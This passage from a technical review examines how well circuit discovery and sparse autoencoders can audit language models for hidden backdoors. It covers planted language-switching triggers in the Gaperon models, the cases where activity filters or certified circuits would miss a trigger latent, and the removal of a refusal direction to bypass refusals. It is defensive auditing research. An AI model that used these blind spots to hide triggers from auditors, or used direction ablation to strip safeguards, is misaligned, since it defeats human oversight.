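|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
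| MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Latents were therefore about as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent. Most of their advantage came from addition, where reuse was 41%. Reuse was between 2% and 5% on logic and the two sets of science questions. Dictionaries four times as large did not improve reuse on the three tasks where it was highest.

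A consensus circuit can leave out latents that the model needs for individual examples. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. Ablating the 256 latents shared by at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top latents instead reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template used to write the prompts, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

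Some of the variation comes from the scoring method. Li and Subramani repeated the component analysis with a second attribution method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23 (shared units divided by all units that appear in at least one of the circuits). Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both were found with the first method. A difference between circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model did something different.

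### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the strongest reason not to worry about such differences. In their copying task, a model reads five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then sees the first five words again and has to produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four in proportion to how common the words were. With three independent samples for each of these five conditions, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

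The extraction method, ACDC, works on the connections between attention heads and MLP layers. It replaces the signal along a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the model's output barely changes. The average overlap between circuits from different word-frequency bands ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.76 in the smallest. Circuits from two samples of the same band overlapped only slightly more, by 0.013 to 0.032, so most of the differences would have appeared without any change in word frequency. Even the lowest overlap was far above the 0.014 or so expected from two random circuits of that size.

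To see whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on one another's prompts. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71%. The connections unique to one band were mostly general-purpose. When the researchers added them to this smaller core, the gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself.

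Makou and colleagues also copied internal activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the answer to the first prompt at least 94% of the time. They call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". A model often has several routes that do the same job, and small differences in the data can decide which one the extraction method keeps. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

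Some tests also make a circuit seem more complete than it is. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the extraction method rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this looser test raised the accuracy of the core common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. An auditor who relied on this test could mistake a partial circuit for a nearly complete explanation.

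These results substantially weaken the argument that an explanation must be wrong because another dataset gives a different one, but they are weaker evidence that the explanation is complete. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands had 72% accuracy on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and on subject–verb agreement the gap reversed in four of the five models. Still, someone who had studied only common words would have had a noticeably worse explanation of how this model copied rare ones.

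The four bands span a factor of only about 150 in word frequency, and every prompt requires the same computation. A trigger made of ordinary words could still start a computation that no other prompt uses. The tests also could not reliably detect a band's advantage if it was smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and a change confined to one prompt in a thousand would be far smaller. Makou and colleagues did not look at features inside a component, so two circuits that share an MLP layer might still depend on different latents within it.

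### When an input starts a different computation

Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real change of mechanism. They trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a table it had memorised. Prompts that differed only in the cue could have different correct answers. In six of the ten models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recall from the table depended on MLP layers.

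The tests easily distinguished these two computations. Circuits for different cues overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated samples with the same cue. Adding the connections specific to one computation did not help on the other, and the measure that had ranged from 81% to 97% across frequency bands was about −6% here.

A backdoor trigger works much like the second cue, except that the auditor does not know it exists. Makou and colleagues detected the change because they had prompts with both cues and tested each circuit on both. If their data had contained only the first cue, every sample would have given a circuit for copying, and those circuits would have agreed closely while all omitting the memorised table. Makou and colleagues' reply to the worry about changing circuits therefore holds for inputs that use a known computation, but an auditor cannot assume that an untested input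 does.

Even with both cues in the data, ACDC would probably have trouble finding the part of the model that detects the cue. Each corrupted prompt kept the same cue as the original, so ACDC would remove any connection whose signal depended only on the cue. Attribution similarly gives no score to a latent that fires equally on the original and corrupted prompts.

Ordinary changes in wording might also lead a pretrained model to use different computations. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The prompts fell into two groups of sentence templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the groups.

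Some variation between circuits is an artefact of scoring, and Wu and colleagues reduced it. Instead of multiplying a unit's total change in activation by an average slope, as Li and Subramani did, they multiply the slope $\partial M/\partial a$ at each step $k$ between the corrupted and clean inputs by the change in activation during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

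This gave circuits that were at least as stable as before, and often more stable, across repeated samples of the same template. The circuits still differed between templates, even in models whose training had forced most weights to zero. Wu and colleagues had thought such training might merge the separate circuits.

They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in countless ways. That conclusion seems too strong for evidence that is mostly about structure. The standard of Makou and colleagues would require testing whether the circuits for one group of templates also work on the other. Wu and colleagues do give one example of a functional difference. When they took a circuit for encouraging plural verbs from one prompt and used it to intervene on another, the model favoured singular verbs. This suggests that some differences between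 circuits are real, but one case does not show how common such failures are.

The choice of contrast text can also determine whether an analysis finds anything. *CircuitSteer* (2026) identifies SAE circuits that are more characteristic of target prompts than of contrast prompts, then uses them to steer the model. One experiment on Gemma-2-2B changed only the contrast prompts. For RTP, a set of prompts for studying toxic output, replacing the usual contrast with unrelated web text reduced the overlap between circuits to 0.07. The steering vectors remained fairly similar, with a cosine of at least 0.60, and steering still worked. Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern.

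The same change made the method fail completely for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions, and a feature's score was its probability on those prompts minus its probability on the contrast prompts. With web text as the contrast, features for the multiple-choice format also scored highly. To isolate sycophancy, the contrast prompts had to share that format, and an auditor can choose such prompts only for a behaviour they already suspect.

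### Certificates of stability

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for guaranteeing that a circuit does not depend on a few particular examples. The method works with any rule that turns a dataset into a circuit. It deletes each example with probability $p$, applies the rule to the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component is left out of the circuit without a certificate.

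The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes all the examples involved, and the change cannot affect that run. At worst, every other run changes its vote, so the share of votes for a decision falls by at most $1-p^r$. A decision that began with a share above $\tau$ therefore keeps its majority if

$$\tau - (1-p^r) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

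Because the vote shares are estimated from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The default settings for image models, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, give $r=1$. Anani and colleagues report values of $r$ up to 59, but even with $\tau$ close to 1, $r=59$ requires deleting almost 99% of the examples in each run, which would shrink a dataset of 1,000 prompts to about 12.

The certified circuits were smaller and usually at least as accurate. In GPT-2 Small, they matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits on three language tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits for individual ImageNet classes reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and were about half the size. The components on which the method abstained often responded to things that accompany an object, such as the wrist under a digital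 watch.

On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the certified circuits had 94% accuracy while the full model had 7%. The gap is partly due to Anani and colleagues testing each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit could score perfectly by answering "crocodile" to every image. Whatever the reason for the gap, a circuit that succeeds where the model fails cannot explain the failures an auditor is usually looking for.

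The guarantee also does not cover inputs unlike those in the dataset. If the data lacked a trigger, an activity filter would exclude a latent specific to that trigger in all 1,000 runs, and the method would certify the latent as outside the circuit by a unanimous vote. Anani and colleagues found that the neurons certified as outside a circuit rarely fired on the dataset. They state that the guarantees are relative to the dataset and warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model.

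Adding a few prompts with the trigger might not be enough to change this. Suppose the filter keeps a latent whenever at least one trigger prompt survives the deletion. With $p=0.6$, it would keep the latent in 40% of runs if the dataset had one trigger prompt, 64% with two, 92% with five, and 95% with six. The method could certify the latent as part of the circuit only with six or more. With one to five, it would abstain, and the latent would end up in the same group as the wrists. An auditor using this method should therefore examine the abstentions before the certified circuit, since they are the most likely place to find a latent for something rare in the data.

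## A refusal direction that web-text training did not capture

The comparisons so far varied the text used to analyse a model. The text used to train an SAE also matters, because researchers cannot recover a latent the SAE never learned by changing the prompts later. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) isolated this factor in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* by training two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with identical settings but different text.

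The model was Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, took their input from the residual stream about halfway through the model, and were trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on web text from the Pile, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Kissane and colleagues wrapped each Pile document in the markers that normally surround a user's message, so both training sets had the chat format. But the Pile presumably contained few harmful requests to a chatbot.

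By standard quality measures, either SAE seemed adequate for most purposes. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the web-text SAE explained 75%. On the Pile, the web-text SAE explained 81% and the chat SAE explained 74%.

### Rebuilding a known direction

It is usually hard to say whether an SAE has missed something, because nobody has a list of the features it should contain. Kissane and colleagues got around this with the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had previously shown to control whether a chat model refuses a request. To compute it, they ran the model on 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

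$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then passed the same activations through each SAE and subtracted the averages of the reconstructions. The decoder's constant term cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of latent directions:

$$\hat r = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \bar f_{i,\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_{i,\,\text{harmless}}$$

The weight $\Delta_i$ is how much more latent $i$ fires on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The distance between $\hat r$ and $r$ measures how much of the refusal direction the SAE loses, and the weights show which latents represent the rest.

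The chat SAE's reconstruction was closer to $r$ in both angle and length. The gap was much larger when Kissane and colleagues used only a few latents. They took the $k$ latents with the largest $|\Delta_i|$ and refitted the weights to best approximate $r$. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

The web-text dictionary contained some of the information, but in fragments that a reader would be unlikely to recognise. Of its two latents with the largest positive weights, one fired on chat markers, often at the end of the assistant's reply, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. In the chat SAE, the corresponding two fired on the markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Kissane and colleagues call these interpretations shallow, but they took the example texts for both SAEs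 from the same 4 million tokens of chat, so a difference in labelling data can't explain the contrast. An activity filter would not have helped, since the fragments were active on the harmful prompts.

For the steering comparison, they picked the latent in each SAE whose direction $d$ was closest to $r$ and removed that direction from the activations at every token and layer:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\, d$$

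This is a stronger intervention than setting the latent to zero, because it removes the direction even where the latent is inactive. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat latent's direction bypassed more refusals than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more than removing $r$ itself. The web-text latent fired on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and Kissane and colleagues think it represents references to harm in general. They checked some of the answers to make sure the model still worked, but did not measure how much the intervention damaged its other abilities.

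### The dataset mattered more than the model

Kissane and colleagues also trained a pair of SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. They again compared each reconstruction with the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on chat text came closer to that direction than the chat-model SAE trained on web text.

One possible explanation is that the base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and chat training mostly connects that distinction to refusing. In any case, an auditor cannot assume that an SAE is suitable just because it was trained on activations from the model under audit. The choice of training text also seems to matter more than the amount. An SAE trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE with four times as much data.

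The main limitations are that the experiment used one small model, an older SAE design, and only one SAE per dataset. The scattering is probably not peculiar to Qwen, since Krzyzanowski first noticed it in a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Having only one SAE per dataset is a more serious weakness, because chance affects which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that good reconstruction does not guarantee that another run will learn the same features. A second web-text SAE might therefore have had a better refusal latent. Still, a gap of more than 32 latents to one is large, and the base-model result supports the same conclusion.

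The refusal direction is also an imperfect benchmark. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one direction and uses pretrained SAEs to separate latents shared by several categories of refusal from those specific to one.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, even found a useful refusal latent in a general-text SAE for Qwen3-1.7B. The SAE had 32,768 latents, as many as those of Kissane and colleagues, and the refusals concerned questions the model could not answer. On each of 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, pushing the activations along this latent's direction made the opening of a refusal the most likely next token. Only about a third of these openings turned into actual refusals. The latent's direction and two others found by different methods were 50 to 81 degrees apart,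 yet each could trigger refusal openings, so a latent can be useful for steering even if it is far from the reference direction.

### Why rare concepts get no latent

Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile but harmful instructions are not, so a latent for them would have done little to reduce the SAE's training loss. By the rule of Templeton and colleagues, the threshold frequency for a concept to get its own latent is roughly one over the number of live latents, or about once in 33,000 tokens if all 32,768 are live. Suppose one chat in 20 contains a harmful request and the average chat has 400 tokens. Such requests then occur once in 8,000 tokens, well above the threshold. If they occur once in a million tokens of web text, they are about 30 times too rare.

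To find this rule, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that each named a concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, but when the team plotted coverage against concept frequency multiplied by the number of live latents, all three dictionaries fell on roughly the same curve.

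They suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item has a frequency of about $C/n$ for some constant $C$. If a dictionary with $M$ live latents covered the $M$ most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency of about $C/M$, so doubling the dictionary would halve the threshold.

Covering rare concepts by enlarging the dictionary would therefore take far more compute. The largest Claude dictionary would need about 80 times as many live latents to cover a one-in-a-billion concept. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, as Templeton and colleagues assume for their estimate, it would also need about 80 times as much training text. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it would rise by a factor of nearly 7,000. Making the concept 80 times more common in the training text should improve its chances of being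 learned by a similar amount, with almost no extra compute.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the relevant frequency was in the SAE's training text or the model's, because the two were very similar. Kissane and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the SAE's training text, so their result shows that this text matters independently of the model's.

General text can be enough if the dictionary is large and the concept is not too rare. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text with base GPT-4o. That is 64 times as many latents and 340 times as much text as Kissane and colleagues used. The researchers applied the SAE to chats with later versions of the model and found latents that control emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave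 far beyond that task.

But a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily contain everything in a smaller one. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* examines 22 safety-relevant latents from the smallest Claude dictionary and finds related latents in the largest for only seven of them. This is one reader's count, so it is only weak evidence.

### Training on the domain of concern

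A cheaper approach is to keep the general SAE and train a small second one on what it leaves unexplained. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, ran a general SAE on text from one domain and trained 1,024 extra latents to predict its reconstruction error $e$, using

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat e\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

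where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is a sparsity penalty. The combined reconstruction is $\hat x + \hat e$. The second SAE has no constant term, so it adds nothing when its latents are silent, and performance on general text barely changed. By contrast, fine-tuning the whole SAE on United Nations debates reduced the variance it explained on general text from 72% to 52%.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from training on the error. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the general SAE and trained only those on the debates, the enlarged SAE explained just as much variance, 77%, with slightly more latents active. Most of the benefit may come from having extra latents and training them on the right text.

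O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models only on medical questions and answers. These SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations, while their examples from a general SAE on the same text included latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". The medical SAEs also left less reconstruction error than the general ones, and less of it was linearly predictable, which suggests that they had learned features that the general ones missed.

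Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, reduced the amount of domain text that a researcher must supply. They used a few examples to search a large corpus for similar text, then fine-tuned a general SAE on the results. They also tried replacing the average loss with a tilted one:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}(z_i)}\Big)$$

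Here $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are the data points in a training batch. When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and when $t$ is large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 data points have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The average is 1.009, but the tilted loss at $t=2$ is about 6.5, so the one badly reconstructed point dominates training. Tilting therefore addresses the problem that an average hides rare features. But a trigger that is absent from the batch still contributes nothing, and a garbled document could dominate just as a trigger could.

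The simplest remedy is to add relevant text to the ordinary training mix. Anthropic researchers found few latents specific to bioweapons in their largest Claude dictionary. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items more broadly, such as bombs and drugs. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), adding synthetic text about bioweapons produced more specific latents, including one for modifying pathogens. *Circuits Updates* presents this as an early result and gives no measure of how much coverage improved.

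| Remedy | Text from the domain | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Second SAE trained on the error (Koriagin and colleagues) | 1 billion tokens per domain | Variance explained on Russian text rose from 46% to 73% in one model and from 66% to 71% in another |
| SAE trained only on the domain (O'Neill and colleagues) | About 50 million tokens | 15–20% more variance explained on medical text |
| Fine-tuning on retrieved text (Muhamed and colleagues) | Five biographies, used to retrieve 8 million tokens | Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 76% to 88.5% |
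| Oversampling (Anthropic) | Synthetic text, amount not given | More specific latents |

The accuracy figures come from using SHIFT to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. The advantage nearly disappeared after Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier, with accuracy at 89.5% compared with 89% for the general SAE.

All of these remedies require text from the domain the auditor is worried about. Five examples may be enough to start a search, but someone has to choose them, and the corpus has to contain more text like them. That is feasible for bioweapons or harmful requests. If a trigger is an arbitrary phrase that nobody suspects, the auditor has nothing to retrieve or oversample. Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger in their language-switching models, so they could train SAEs with and without it, but an auditor usually would not know the trigger.

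### Harmful intent and a French living room

Training SAEs on data from the right domain can still bring only a modest improvement. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The published SAEs for this model were trained on the chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as prompts, much like that of Kissane and colleagues' web-text SAE. The team used chats to train some SAEs from scratch and to fine-tune others. Both approaches helped about equally.

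They then tested whether the latents could identify prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They compared the latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. The probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single latent did not fit even the training examples well, and fine-tuning on chats closed only about half of the gap between it and the probe. A combination of about 20 latents fitted the training examples but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

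Some of the relevant information was missing from the SAEs. A probe trained on the reconstructions instead of the raw activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference, although Smith and colleagues note that their measurements may have been too noisy to detect one. The lack of a clear improvement is discouraging for oversampling, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, since a more specific latent isn't necessarily a better detector.

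The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the SAEs contributed to the probes' excellent results.

A latent may also detect a concept only in the form that was common in training. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues studied a latent in Gemma 2 9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences (0.5 is chance). When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French.

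Many of the latents that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude do work across languages. But text unlike the training data seems to cause problems more generally. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, for example that no latent fires only when another one does. Real SAEs met these conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them as the test data became less similar to it. An auditor who adds harmful English requests to the training text may therefore get a good latent for such requests, but would have to test separately whether it fires on the same requests in French.

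## Language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models

Antoun and colleagues used the language-switching models to test how much harder it is for an auditor to find a trigger without text that contains it. They trained SAEs on text with many, few or no examples of the trigger, then checked which SAEs had latents that responded to it and whether those latents controlled the model's behaviour. This is the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of when SAEs miss a trigger feature.

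Gaperon is a family of English–French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining so that other researchers could study them (*Gaperon*, 2025). The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches a model from English to French, and a different three-word Latin phrase switches it to German. For each phrase, the developers added 25,600 documents that started in English, contained the phrase and continued in the other language. Each document appeared once in training, among trillions of tokens. On 1,000 new English documents, the triggers switched the 8B model to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%.

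### Latents that respond to the trigger

Antoun and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 billion tokens. In the ordinary condition, these came from a sample of Gaperon's pretraining mixture, and about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger. That share was about 1% in the enriched condition and zero in the trigger-free condition. For the 8B model, they trained SAEs with 32,768 and 131,072 latents on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, at layers 15 and 26 of 32. The SAEs were very sparse, with a target of one or five active latents per token.

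Each example had about 1,000 tokens, so a trigger occurred roughly once in 5 million tokens in the ordinary condition and once in 100,000 in the enriched one. By the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues, the trigger was about 40 times too rare in the ordinary condition for a dictionary with 131,072 live latents to learn a feature for it, and just common enough in the enriched one.

To find the relevant latents, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 English prompts that ended in the trigger with two sets of controls. One had 10,000 ordinary requests to translate text into the target language, and the other had 100,000 examples from the pretraining mixture with the triggers removed. The translation requests help to exclude latents that represent French, or translation, in general. The researchers counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero, and on triggered prompts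 they looked only at the last token of the trigger. They then ranked latents by F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which the latent fires. The precision $P$ is the share of its firings that come from triggered prompts.

This is a demanding test because the controls contain so much text. One latent in an attention SAE fired on 99.4% of the French triggers but had a precision of only 0.213, for an F1 of 0.351. If every control token counted, it fired on about 18,000 of roughly 100 million, or fewer than one in 5,000. The test is lenient in another respect, because the controls included no set of similar Latin phrases at the end of English prompts. A latent could therefore get a perfect score by responding to any such phrase.

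Antoun and colleagues did not test activity filters, but their precision figures also allow a rough check. In the SAE that gave the best control over French, the top detector had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.998. It would have fired about ten times on the 100 million control tokens, or once per 10 million, which is well below the minimum frequency in the filters of Ge and colleagues and of Winnicki and colleagues. Several detectors in the MLP SAEs had a precision that rounds to 1.000, so they could have fired at most two or three times. A researcher who applied one of these filters to trigger-free text would have removed the best trigger latents in the dictionary. Antoun and colleagues have released their SAEs as Gaperon-Scope, so someone could now test this directly.

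### Separate tests for control

Antoun and colleagues call a latent a detector if it has a high F1 score, and a causal handle only if ablating it stops the language switch or steering with it causes a switch.

For ablation, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and left out a set $S$ of selected latents:

$$\hat x_{\setminus S} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j \notin S} f_j(x)\, d_j$$

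The researchers generated continuations for 100 triggered prompts and used a language-identification program to count how many were in the target language. The drop is the rate with the full reconstruction minus the rate with the selected latents removed. Because this version of ablation discards the reconstruction error, it can break the backdoor even with no latents removed. The researchers therefore counted a drop only if the model still switched languages on at least half of the prompts with the full reconstruction.

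The steering experiments used 100 English prompts without the trigger and added $\alpha\, m_j\, d_j$ to the activations, where $\alpha$ is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 and $m_j$ is an estimate of the latent's highest activation on clean prompts. Unless that estimate has a floor, $m_j$ is zero for the purest detectors, which never fire on clean prompts, and steering with them adds nothing, however powerful the direction $d_j$ might be. Part of the failure to steer with trigger latents could therefore be an artefact of the scale, a problem that ablation does not have.

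The researchers ran these tests only on latents with an F1 above 0.05, and on at most the top ten from each SAE. Circuit studies use a similar filter and cap, but here both rely on text that contains the trigger.

### What enrichment changed

Each row of the table summarises 12 JumpReLU SAEs for the 8B model, one for each combination of activation site, dictionary size and sparsity. The best values in a row can come from different SAEs. The median F1 shows how good a detector the typical SAE contained.

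| Trigger and layer | SAE training text | Best F1 | Median F1 | Best steering rate | Best ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.324 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| French, layer 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| French, layer 26 | Ordinary | 0.296 | 0.130 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| French, layer 26 | Enriched | 0.868 | 0.129 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| German, layer 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.700 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
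| German, layer 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| German, layer 26 | Ordinary | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| German, layer 26 | Enriched | 0.743 | 0.106 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

At layer 15, enrichment mainly made SAEs more likely to learn good detectors. At least one ordinary SAE already had an excellent detector for French, but the typical one did not. With enrichment, ten of the 12 SAEs had a detector with an F1 above 0.99. This roughly fits the frequency rule, under which the typical SAE should learn the trigger only in the enriched condition. The best ablation drop for French roughly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.79. For German, it rose from almost nothing to 0.92, although the best F1 stayed at 0.946.

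Enrichment helped much less at layer 26. The best F1 for French rose from 0.296 to 0.868, but the median stayed at 0.13, so most SAEs still lacked a good detector even with a trigger in one of every 100 examples. The best drop for French stayed at 0.06. An auditor who trained one SAE at that layer, even with the right text, would probably have missed the French trigger.

The results also depended on the SAE's design. Antoun and colleagues tried Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once. At layer 26 with enriched text, the best one had an F1 of 0.959 for French, compared with 0.868 for the best JumpReLU SAE. But no Matryoshka SAE at either layer steered more than 2% of clean prompts into French or reduced the triggered switch to French by more than 6 percentage points.

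These are all the best results from a search, measured on 100 prompts, and the published confidence intervals do not correct for this selection. The effects at layer 15 are too large for this selection to explain, but differences of a few points elsewhere in the table are weak evidence of a real effect.

### Detectors that control nothing

The split between detection and control is clearest across activation sites. In the enriched SAEs at layer 15, detectors for the French trigger reached an F1 of 1.0 at all three sites. But ablating the selected latents in the attention and MLP SAEs reduced the rate of switching by at most 2 percentage points, and steering with them produced French on at most 2% of clean prompts. In the best residual-stream SAE, ablation reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the outputs were in English. Steering with a latent from the same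 SAE produced French on 89% of clean prompts.

An earlier study of the same backdoor, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), explains most of this. The researchers used activation patching to trace the French trigger through the 8B model. They replaced the trigger with noise, so that the model stayed in English, and then copied in one component's activation from a run with the real trigger. They measured that component's contribution as the share of the model's preference for French that this restored.

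In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one. No single head contributes more than about 3%, and the top ten together contribute 20% to 25%. The signal then travels along the residual stream, and no MLP layer between 5 and 30 individually contributes positively. The last MLP layer turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

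An MLP latent at layer 15 can fire on every trigger because its layer takes as input a residual stream that contains the signal. But the language switch does not depend on that layer's output, so removing the latent changes nothing. The whole signal does pass through the residual stream at the last trigger token. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted that position at any layer they tested, they removed about 95% of the effect or more, depending on the type of corruption. Corrupting it can also make the output incoherent, which is one reason to look for a single latent to remove instead.

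Latents near the output can also mislead. At layer 31, the last layer, Antoun and colleagues found three candidate latents for the French trigger. The top one fired on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. By the standard attribution score, it was among the 20 most important latents on 92% of the prompts. Yet steering with any of the three produced French at most 3% of the time, and with all three ablated, the share of French continuations went from 71% to 77%. These latents seem to reflect a switch to French that has already happened in the model. A circuit study that ranked latents by attribution would have put them near the top of its explanation, but deleting them would not have removed the backdoor.

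The same split occurs in models without a backdoor. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes. They first find the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they push the latent hard on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that then ranks highest in the model's predictions. With $r$ as its rank, $p$ as its probability and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, they compute

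$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

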